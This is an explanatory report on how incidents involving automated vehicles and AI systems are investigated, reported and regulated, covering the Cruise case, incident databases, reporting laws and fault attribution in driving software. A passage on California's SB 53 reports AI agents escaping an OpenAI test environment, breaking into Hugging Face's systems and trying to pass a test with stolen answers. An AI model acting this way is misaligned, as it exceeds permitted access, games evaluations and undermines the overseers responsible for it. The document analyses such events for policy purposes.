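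Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 to update their software. Its chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in briefing regulators left, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. The consent order required regular reports and quarterly meetings with NHTSA (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*). The criminal charge was for providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise admitted to submitting the report, and its agreement with prosecutors lasts three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

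The fines total just over $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told regulators rather than for hitting or dragging the woman. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise eventually had to shut down its operations. An analyst who starts with accountability would therefore treat the company's conduct in the following month as part of the incident. That conduct made it harder for regulators to judge whether Cruise's other cars were safe, and those cars kept running for more than three weeks.

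Fines also go to the government. The injured woman's compensation came from a private settlement, which press reports in May 2024 put at between $8 million and $12 million. If those figures are right, the settlement cost Cruise several times as much as all the official penalties combined. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi business in December 2024.

The inquiry also shows a drawback of putting responsibility first. Quinn Emanuel's 109-page report deals largely with who knew what and who told whom. Safety engineering was outside the scope of both that report and the technical analysis, so Koopman had to combine the two to work out what designers could learn. He also advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain regulators' trust.

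### When a response follows an AI harm

Cruise had a regulator that could demand reports and punish it for bad ones. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked at what happens more generally in *From Incidents to Insights*, studying all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025, with 4,743 attached reports. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and by whether the developer and deployer were known and were the same organisation. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a *response*, and compared similar incidents with and without one.

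A response is supposed to be an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. Only five of the 163 reports that editors tagged as responses met that definition. (One passage of the study gives the total as 64, but 163 fits its other figures.) The rest were mainly companies' comments to journalists or regulators, and reactions from victims, parents and legislators. Companies often blamed someone else. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, for example, its developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it to their own practice. In the official statements, companies promised to learn and improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently. One of these statements was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

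Richards and colleagues found that incidents were no more likely to get a response when the responsible party was known. The developer and deployer were the same organisation in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4 per cent of all incidents, but in 29 per cent of those with responses.

The first gap amounts to only about six of the 48 incidents and could be chance. The gap for unknown parties, about 14 incidents where we would expect four or five, is too large to be chance. Some 80 per cent of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes, and the responses came from other people demanding action, so the gap does not mean that anonymous wrongdoers are more willing to answer for themselves. The share of deepfakes is probably higher because editors began recording responses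 only in 2023, just as deepfakes were becoming common.

The identity of the victim seemed to matter too. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay had harmed users, but opened an internal investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. Seven of the incidents in which a company built and deployed a system that harmed its users had responses. Public authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trade or data protection law. Most of the others brought little more than an acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature. Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Richards and colleagues stress that the database reflects what the English-language press covers and what a few editors submit. Still, the cases are consistent with the argument that companies respond more fully when someone can compel them.

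Public pressure sometimes created a duty where none had existed. In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. The police could not recover the images or identify who had made them. Parents organised, and a 14-year-old student went to Washington with her mother to argue for a new law. New Jersey committed to drafting legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill against such images. The debate focused on punishing the people who make and share them. Richards and colleagues observe that it largely overlooked the social media companies whose services let people share deepfakes anonymously, which makes the perpetrators hard to find.

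## The view that incidents should first be recorded in a common form

Richards and colleagues could count official responses to AI incidents only because the editors of the AI Incident Database had begun to record them. People who put recording first think that almost everything outsiders want to learn from incidents likewise depends on what somebody chose to write down. Even the findings of good inquiries cannot be combined unless the teams recorded the same things in the same way.

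Separate records can hide a shared problem, as an invented example shows. Three companies run delivery robots in similar towns, where one road crossing in ten is on a slope. In one year, each company has ten collisions, three of them on slopes. Even if slopes made no difference, a company would have three or more collisions on slopes in about one year out of 14, so each could reasonably blame chance. Together, the companies have nine such collisions out of 30, and chance would produce nine or more in only about one year out of 500. The pooled figures suggest that the robots handle hills badly. But the companies can pool their figures only if all three noted the slope and agreed on what counts as a collision, and they also need to know what share of crossings were on slopes.

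The studies of California's disengagements did not have records like these, so nobody can compare their figures for perception. By contrast, the Mountain View crash was easy to compare with three other Autopilot crashes, partly because the NTSB had investigated all four.

Cybersecurity has a common record of known software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each one an identifier, so that researchers, companies and governments can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Paeth and colleagues, who modelled their AI Incident Database on this programme, find no equally successful shared practice for AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues agree that inconsistent records limit what the field can learn, but add that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, because somebody still has to analyse them.

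### Frameworks for classifying and reporting

The AI Incident Database separates basic facts from classification. Its editors attach press reports to each incident and record the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Other groups then add their own sets of labels, such as the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which deals with technical causes.

Another, the AI Harm Framework, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Annotators who use it record whether harm is *tangible*, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, or *intangible*. They also record whether the harm has occurred or may yet occur, and assign it to categories such as financial loss or violations of human rights. The cyclist's broken wrist would be tangible harm to physical health that has occurred. Intangible harm is harder to record consistently,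 and CSET's researchers warn that it may be measured differently across reporting efforts.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a third scheme, the MIT causal taxonomy, for a catalogue of AI risks. An annotator records whether a human or an AI system was the cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. A companion taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies both taxonomies to real incidents.

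The causal labels are quick to apply but coarse. An annotator would probably give the same three labels to Facebook's mistranslation and to the Cruise car's dragging of a pedestrian, since in both cases an AI system caused unintended harm after its release. Counting these labels could show whether deliberate misuse is becoming a larger share of incidents, but it would not help an engineer work out what to repair.

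Two other proposals concern the report that a company or witness files, before any annotator sees it. In 2025, Dixon and Frase of CSET proposed standard components for a mandatory report: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding circumstances. They also proposed that companies attach technical documentation such as *model cards*, which summarise how a model was built and tested. Their measures of harm include whether it can be remedied and how often it occurs.

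In February 2025, the OECD published its common reporting framework, a set of 29 criteria intended as a benchmark for all countries and sectors. Reporters state how the system was being used, how autonomous it was and whether several AI systems were interacting. They classify the system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Other categories cover overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error. Reporters can also specify which groups suffered harm, such as children, trade unions or businesses.

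### Reporting duties in law

None of these frameworks requires anyone to report incidents, but the European Union, several American states and the US vehicle safety regulator have each created legal duties to report, with different triggers and deadlines.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report *serious incidents*. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days.

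In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect before then.

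Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law has four triggers:

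1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

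A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The emergency office's page for the law, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has a portal where members of the public can also file confidential reports. Another clause, reproduced by CounselStack, would let the office designate federal reporting rules that are equivalent or stricter, but the United States has no general federal law on AI.

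New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. An earlier version would have tied reports to critical harm, defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has adopted the same definition in its Senate Bill 315 (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). A developer that operates in all three states will therefore have one definition to apply but at least two deadlines to meet.

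The US order on automated-vehicle crashes is older and has produced thousands of reports. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. Companies that NHTSA has named must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

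Companies have five days to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Reports of lesser crashes involving these systems are due by the fifteenth of the following month if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Penalties for late or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

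The five-day deadline is more lenient than the one-day deadline Cruise faced in 2023. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only reportable condition is a tow-away, a change criticised in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), asks the White House budget office to approve the reporting form for another three years and says the agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

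### What the forms leave out

The table compares the main fields in these frameworks and laws. It leaves out harm, which most of them cover in some detail.

| Framework or law | Technical fields | Contextual fields | Accountability fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Only in added taxonomies | Only in attached press reports and taxonomies | Alleged developer and deployer |
| MIT causal taxonomy | None | Before or after release | Human or AI cause; intentional or not |
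| CSET's 2025 components | System and model documentation | Surrounding circumstances | No separate component |
| OECD's 29 criteria | Failures in data, model or system | Use, autonomy, overreliance, misuse, human error | Usage rights |
| European Commission's template | Product and software version; what went wrong; likely cause | Dates of start, end and detection | Provider that files the report |
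| California's SB 53 | Brief summary | Date and brief summary | Developer that files the report |
| NHTSA's crash order | Type and version of automation | Road, crash scene, operating conditions | Company that files the report; any police investigation |

Accountability is the weakest column. Most entries identify a company, which helps, but the fields do not show who approved a design or who could have stopped its release. If Uber had filed a report on the Tempe crash with only these fields, readers would probably have learned which software was driving and that the road was dark. They would have depended on Uber's own narrative to learn that it had removed the second employee from the car or had rarely checked its videos.

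The public sees even less than the regulator, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions, and the narrative. Outside engineers need the version to tell whether a fault has returned, and outside safety specialists need the other two to understand the circumstances.

Whether short forms are a defect depends on their purpose. NHTSA describes its order as an early warning, which should give it enough information to decide which crashes to follow up. A date, a vehicle and an injury may be enough for that, but a researcher looking for common causes needs much more. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on which of these purposes AI incident reports should serve, which is one reason the forms differ so much.

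They suggest a compromise in which the first report is brief and later ones fill in the causes. Reporters would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, as annotators already do with technical causes in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy. The suggestion seems sensible, since a company rarely knows the cause of an incident two days after it happened. The Commission has adopted part of it by leaving root causes to a final report. But it has not defined the "end date" of an incident, which might be the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering from the effects.

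NHTSA's experience also shows that a common form does not guarantee comparable data. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's web page for the reports, lists several problems. Companies have mislabelled automated driving systems as Level 2 systems, and vice versa. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Companies also do not have to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. The robot example has the same problem, because we do not know how many of the crossings were on slopes. NHTSA declined to add mileage in 2026 because it does not intend the order as a scorecard.

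Forms for other AI systems will have the same difficulty with incidents that a company never notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also reviewed the published safety frameworks of eleven leading developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. A company without such a process may have little information to record on a form.

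### Several taxonomies or one standard

The AI Incident Database and the OECD differ on what a common record should be. The database provides a shared list of incidents to which anyone can apply their own categories, while the OECD would have everyone answer the same questions.

The database's founder, Sean McGregor, has argued that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. An engineer could classify the Mountain View crash as a lane-detection error, a safety specialist as a failure to monitor the driver, and a lawyer as a disregarded warning. If the database had only one field for the cause, its editors would have to choose one. With several taxonomies, a researcher can keep all three and see whether, for example, lane-detection errors tend to occur alongside weak monitoring.

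AI technology also changes faster than the categories used to describe it. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. The database can add a new taxonomy and keep the old ones, whereas a single standard has to be revised, and each revision makes new records harder to compare with old ones.

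The main weakness of having several taxonomies is the labour of applying them. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, CSET's taxonomy covered 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents, and Goals, Methods and Failures covered 188. Each therefore left most incidents unlabelled, and a comparison between the two could use at most a quarter of the database. Sidhu and colleagues still found no taxonomy that covered every incident. Paeth and colleagues fairly describe CSET's labels as an illustration of what annotation can do, but a regulator can't use labels this incomplete to allocate inspectors.

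The case for the OECD's approach is strongest where laws overlap. A multinational company should not have to describe one failure in five incompatible ways, and a common form would let regulators in different countries search one another's reports. The European Commission seems to accept this argument. Its draft guidance on Article 73 aims to align with the OECD's framework, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Rules will still overlap. Banks in the EU already report major computer failures under a separate law, and would also report under the AI Act only if an incident involved fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

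Sidhu and colleagues treat definitions differently from taxonomies. A definition determines who has a legal duty, so two conflicting definitions cause real problems for a company subject to both. Taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. This distinction removes much of the disagreement, since the OECD could standardise what counts as an incident while the database's annotators continued to classify causes in several ways.

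The two approaches still conflict over who should classify the cause. The OECD's categories include overreliance and human error, and the person filling in the form may have an interest in the answer. After the collision between the robot and the cyclist, the robot's builder might choose "human error" because the remote employee was looking at another screen, while the grocery chain might report a model failure. Both answers would be defensible, so a later count of "human error" would depend partly on which company filed each report. The "operator takeover" class in California's disengagement data had a similar flaw.

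Recording causes as free text also has a drawback, because somebody then has to sort the entries by their wording, as happened with California's early reports. A common form would therefore be most useful for facts that the parties have little room to dispute, such as the software version, the speed, the number of screens per employee and the time of each warning. Annotators not involved in the event could then classify its causes under more than one taxonomy. Someone would have to pay them, and their coverage of the AI Incident Database so far suggests that finding the money would be the main difficulty.

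### Should near misses be reported?

The laws also differ in how much harm an event must cause before anyone has to report it. The US crash order requires a company to report an automated taxi that scrapes a parked car and does $1,200 of damage, but not one that stops just short of a child, because a "crash" requires a physical impact. Article 73 applies only after serious harm. Of California's four triggers, only the deception trigger can apply before anyone has been harmed.

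In its notice, NHTSA defends its choice by citing the burden of reporting. It expects about 110 companies to submit about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours to prepare. The 2025 changes helped to cut the estimated total from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. If companies had to report ten near misses for each of the roughly 5,400 automated vehicle crashes that NHTSA expects annually, they would spend about 108,000 more hours a year, over five times the present total. The ratio of ten is an assumption, because nobody collects the figures that would show the real one.

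Near misses are also harder to define than crashes. NHTSA wants an objective definition of a crash so that companies do not have to decide which events qualify. A company can usually tell whether its car touched something, but to identify a near miss it has to judge what would have happened if circumstances had been slightly different. Two equally careful companies might therefore file very different numbers of reports, and a careless company could use the unclear definition to justify filing none.

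Dixon and Frase nevertheless count near misses as incidents and want companies to report all of them, however minor. Their supporters argue that minor events can reveal a pattern before anyone is killed. For example, repeated stops close to pedestrians might reveal a fault in prediction. Reporting could cost much less than NHTSA's method implies, because a company need not complete a full form for each event. It could send a monthly count of hard braking near pedestrians, together with the distance its cars had driven. The distance would also allow the missing crash rate to be calculated. A count would provide little information about causes, but it could help a regulator decide what to investigate.

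California's SB 53 received its first prominent test in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an internal OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed its agents' role. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

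Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the answer less certain. With no deaths or injuries, only the deception trigger could apply, and they examined its elements one by one:

- Deception: the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but public accounts at the time did not establish whether they had hidden what they were doing.
- Evaluation: the breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had apparently designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.
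- Catastrophic risk: this was the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial damage is a long way from one that kills dozens of people.

Arnold and Llerena object to the structure of this reporting threshold as well as to how high it is. A developer must report only if it concludes that all these conditions hold, yet officials would need the report to judge whether they do. Under NHTSA's rules, by contrast, a carmaker's duty to report begins when it receives an allegation of a crash, whether or not it has verified the facts, and it can correct the report later. They also argue that the government would learn little from a law covering mainly mass casualties, because everyone would already know about an event on that scale.

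An intruder got into Hugging Face's systems, so the breach was not strictly a near miss, and it could well be an incident under the OECD's broad definition. Adding near misses to SB 53 would therefore not necessarily cover a similar breach. If lawmakers kept the threshold of death or injury and only extended it to events that could plausibly have killed or injured someone, a developer could still argue that this breach could not have done so. Lawmakers would also have to decide how minor a harm to count and whether to include unreleased models.

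GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, treats these as separate gaps in its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief recommends that mandatory reports cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve and require independent investigations of the most serious cases. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. This does not prove that EU law required it to, since OpenAI may have done so out of caution.

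Arnold and Llerena would have developers send a short notice for a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking or biology, and security failures. Detailed disclosure, which is more burdensome, would apply to a narrower set. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the list, because an event that is surprising today may be routine and well understood in a few years.

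OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, so nobody can test the claim. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Until that is clear, officials cannot treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

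SB 53 gives California one other source of information about unreleased models. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of such models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Arnold and Llerena warn that duties of this kind can backfire if the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments, because a company can then report less by assessing less.

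## Can a failure be assigned to one function?

Although engineers who look for the function that failed assume a failure has one location, analysts in systems safety think it usually does not. In their view, many accidents happen because parts that each did roughly what their designers intended did not fit together, so the "failed function" is the one the analyst picked. Counts of failures by function are therefore little help in deciding what to repair if a second competent analyst would have sorted the same crashes differently.

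### Two repairs for one collision

In the earlier braking example, the replay pointed to perception, which detected the pedestrian a second late. But even with that late detection, braking at 6.5 m/s² instead of 6 would have stopped the car in 24.8 m, within the 25 m it had left, so actuation also meets the counterfactual test.

Only perception was at fault, because the brakes met their specification. If the specification had required 6.5 m/s², the same log would show two faults, and repairing either would have prevented the collision.

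Sometimes no single repair is enough. Suppose the engineers can only make detection 0.05 seconds faster and raise braking to 6.2 m/s². The car still hits her with either change alone, but with both it stops about 10 cm short. An analyst who corrected one function at a time would conclude that neither change mattered.

The first view has more support when the analyst varies the scene. With late detection and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop for a pedestrian 40 m ahead only if it is travelling at 14.7 m/s or less. Braking at 6.5 m/s² raises that limit to 15.1 m/s, and braking at 8 m/s² raises it to 16 m/s. Timely detection, with braking still at 6 m/s², raises it to 19.1 m/s, or about 69 km/h. Improving perception helps more than improving braking, so an engineer may reasonably call perception "the" fault. But this comparison only ranks repairs, and the ranking could change in another scene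 or if other repairs were available.

Software can search for such repairs automatically. The tool in *ROCAS* (2024) changes both the scene and the driving software's settings in simulated accidents until the collision no longer happens. In one accident, Baidu's Apollo software hit a saloon moving at 0.98 m/s, just under the 0.99 m/s threshold below which Apollo apparently treats an object as stationary. Raising the saloon's speed to 1.2 m/s prevented the collision, as did lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s. The tool assigned the accident to prediction and gave engineers a specific setting to change. It assigned two other types of accident to perception but found no setting that would have prevented them.

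Another approach is to replace one component at a time with an ideal version. This works for perception, because a simulator holds the true position of every object. But *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) points out that nobody has an ideal planner. Its procedure therefore replaces every component except planning with an ideal version. If the violation still happens, planning is the root cause. If it disappears, the procedure rules out planning and tests the other components separately.

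### When neither function has failed

A planner can pass that test and still have contributed to the crash, as tests of openpilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system, show. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ran it on a simulated motorway and estimated that it collided, or came within a tenth of a second of colliding, about once every 1,250 miles. Many of these failures happened in direct sunlight or heavy rain and at first looked like perception failures.

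In one crash, the sun blinded the camera of a car that was following another car. The perception system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planner received this uncertainty estimate but made little use of it. It planned around the average of the possible positions, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the car ahead. Norden and colleagues concluded that neither system "fails catastrophically" here, and that examining either one in isolation would not reveal such a failure.

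When Autoware lost track of a bus, its planner's input showed an empty road, with no sign that this might be wrong. Openpilot's planner did receive a sign that its input was uncertain. Ignoring that uncertainty is a planning fault if the planner's requirements cover uncertain input. If they don't, the fault lies in the requirements, which belong to neither perception nor planning.

Norden and colleagues suggested two repairs: better vision in bad conditions, and a planner that is more cautious when perception is uncertain. The procedure with ideal components would probably have identified only the first. Perfect perception would have prevented the crash, so the procedure would have attributed the failure to perception and not to planning, even though the perception system had correctly signalled its uncertainty.

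This evidence is limited because Norden and colleagues inferred the sequence from the debugging output of a single crash. Their simulator also had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used and which might have prevented some of the crashes, and the version they tested is now seven years old. However, the Tempe crash had a similar structure. The changing labels were so harmful because of how the software handled tracking history.

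Measuring each function separately does not remove the problem. *MoDitector* (2025), which describes a method for testing one module at a time, notes that errors in perception and prediction distort the measurement of planning when testers compare the plan with the true scene. Its measure for the control module, which steers and brakes, avoids this by comparing the car's movement with the plan instead of the road, so a car that follows a dangerous plan exactly gets a good score for control.

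### What end-to-end models remove from the record

An engineer can trace a fault through the log only if each function passes a readable result to the next. An *end-to-end model*, a single trained network that turns sensor input directly into driving decisions, need not produce such results, so the engineer may have only the camera images and the chosen path. Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing record: simulated replays, intermediate outputs, and vision-language models, which can answer written questions about images.

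In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) combined the first two. They used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes and changes the camera images as the model steers. The two models they tested, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, still output a list of detected objects as a step towards planning. They counted a collision as a planning failure if the model had detected the threat and as a perception failure if it had not. By this measure, planning failures accounted for 95.9 per cent of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8 per cent of SparseDrive's.

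These figures depend on what counts as detected. The team's threshold was a recall of at least 0.5 at distances of 5 to 35 m, which seems to mean that the model must detect the threat at least half the time in that range. In the braking example, perception misses the pedestrian until she is 25 m away and then detects her continuously, so it detects her for about 70 per cent of her time in that range. The collision would therefore count as a planning failure, although the first replay suggested a perception failure. Some of the 95.9 per cent may be late detections of this kind.

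The planning part of these models also works from the network's internal features, not from the readable list of detections. A detection on that list is good evidence that the information was available, but does not prove that the planner received it in a usable form.

The team's attempt at a repair is stronger evidence. They kept perception fixed and retrained only the planning part of each model, using 50 generated scenes per model. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent and SparseDrive's from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. Planning was therefore a good place to intervene, although this does not show what retraining perception would have achieved. Labelling both models' collisions "planning" also hides a difference between their faults. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 points after retraining on scenes designed to make it fail, but by only 6.7 points after retraining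 on scenes designed to make SparseDrive fail.

Where a model outputs no list, researchers can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a fact from the network's internal activity. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses probes to separate two kinds of failure that look the same in the model's output. In a *perceptual failure*, the probe cannot detect the fact either, and a better vision component might help. In a *cognitive failure*, the probe detects the fact but the model still answers wrongly, so better training might help. The test covered simple visual questions, not driving decisions, and a probe cannot show whether the model used the fact.

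*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) tests this more directly by editing the network. It links learned concepts inside end-to-end models to the models' predictions, then alters those concepts while the models run, which is in effect a counterfactual test. The predictions frequently depended on learned correlations that did not necessarily reflect cause and effect. A crash caused by such a correlation may not be a failure of perception, prediction or planning.

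### Asking a model to name the cause

The third substitute is to show the scene to a vision-language model and ask what went wrong. In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the views from a car's six cameras with the planned path drawn on them. They first asked whether the cause lay in the foreground, the background or the weather, then asked for a specific explanation. They report 91.85 per cent accuracy in identifying the category. Asking in two steps also brought the explanations closer to those of human experts, reducing a measure of the difference in meaning from 4.72 to 3.49.

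The experts annotated only 27 failures, so the accuracy figure is imprecise, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A more basic limitation is that the categories describe the scene, not the software. A failure labelled "Weather" could come from poor camera visibility, a forecast that didn't account for the wet road, or a plan that was too fast for that road.

One published example shows why agreement with experts is not enough. The experts and GPT-4o both attributed a collision to rain and a slippery road. But Ma and colleagues counted a collision whenever the planned path came too close to the recorded position of another road user. No car drove that path, so loss of grip could not have caused the collision.

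The explanations were still useful. When Ma and colleagues used them to decide which extra training scenes to generate, the model's average collision rate was 0.19 per cent, compared with 0.31 per cent when they generated scenes without that guidance. A description of the scene can help someone choose similar examples even if its account of the mechanism is wrong.

Driving models that explain their own decisions raise similar doubts. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu and Rao, 2026) uses 7,285 questions to test whether such models can tell which objects in a scene affect what the car should do. Training general-purpose models for driving lowered their scores by 2 to 34 percentage points. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) adds that a model may recommend braking because braking often goes with that kind of question, not because it has recognised the pedestrian. An investigator should therefore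 treat such an explanation as a hypothesis to test by replay.

### Do people classify alike?

If failures had obvious locations, independent analysts should usually name the same one. The usual measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For example, two people who each label 90 per cent of crashes "dry road" at random would agree on 82 per cent by chance. If they agree on 90 per cent, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

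Agreement can be high when coders know the system and share detailed rules. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers assigned failures of AI services to four root causes, including infrastructure and model configuration. They agreed on about 90 per cent of a sample of 31 incidents labelled twice, with a kappa of 0.89. They had refined the rules by discussing their disagreements on a pilot set, so these results show that trained people can apply the same rules consistently, but not that the rules identify the right cause.

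*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and a second coder agreed on all 20 incidents. Two people who disagree on one incident in eight would still agree on all 20 about 7 per cent of the time. The difficult cases are more informative. When a model invented legal citations, the mechanism (a model error) and the consequence (legal liability) belonged to different classes. Both coders chose the consequence, whereas an engineer looking for something to repair would have chosen the mechanism.

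Agreement falls when coders can choose freely among many labels. Three coders applied the taxonomy in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) to five AI security incidents. The overlap between their labels averaged 0.71, on a scale from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical labels). The overlap between ChatGPT's labels and theirs was about 0.55. Paeth and colleagues report a similar problem with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's harm labels, where better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it.

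Language models also disagree with one another. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models sorted 6,639 incidents by vote into 20 categories or "out of scope". Incidents on which they could not agree went into a separate group, which seems better than forcing an answer. The 342 of these incidents described in the style of news reports were harder to measure reliably than those from technical security advisories.

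News reports can also hide differences between incidents. Paeth and colleagues mention two Tesla incidents in the AI Incident Database. In one, a car allegedly in self-driving mode braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. In the other, Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They treat the causes as different, but note that reports of such incidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Two annotators might therefore agree on the same failure label for both incidents without knowing whether the cars had the same fault.

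### Crash narratives and the answer "unknown"

Language models can now read thousands of crash descriptions, so they could be used to classify causes in bulk. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested six models on police accounts of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. The models had to identify simple facts, such as the type of collision and whether the road was wet, and the study compared their answers with the official database. Of the six, GPT-5.5 High agreed with the database most often. However, always giving the most common answer produced higher raw agreement, and a set of keyword rules did about as well as the best model on kappa.

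Agreement with the database depended more on the fact in question than on the model. It was highest for the type of collision and whether pedestrians or cyclists were involved, and lowest for light, road surface and roadworks. A mismatch does not always mean that the model was wrong, since the database may contain errors or include facts that the officer left out of the narrative.

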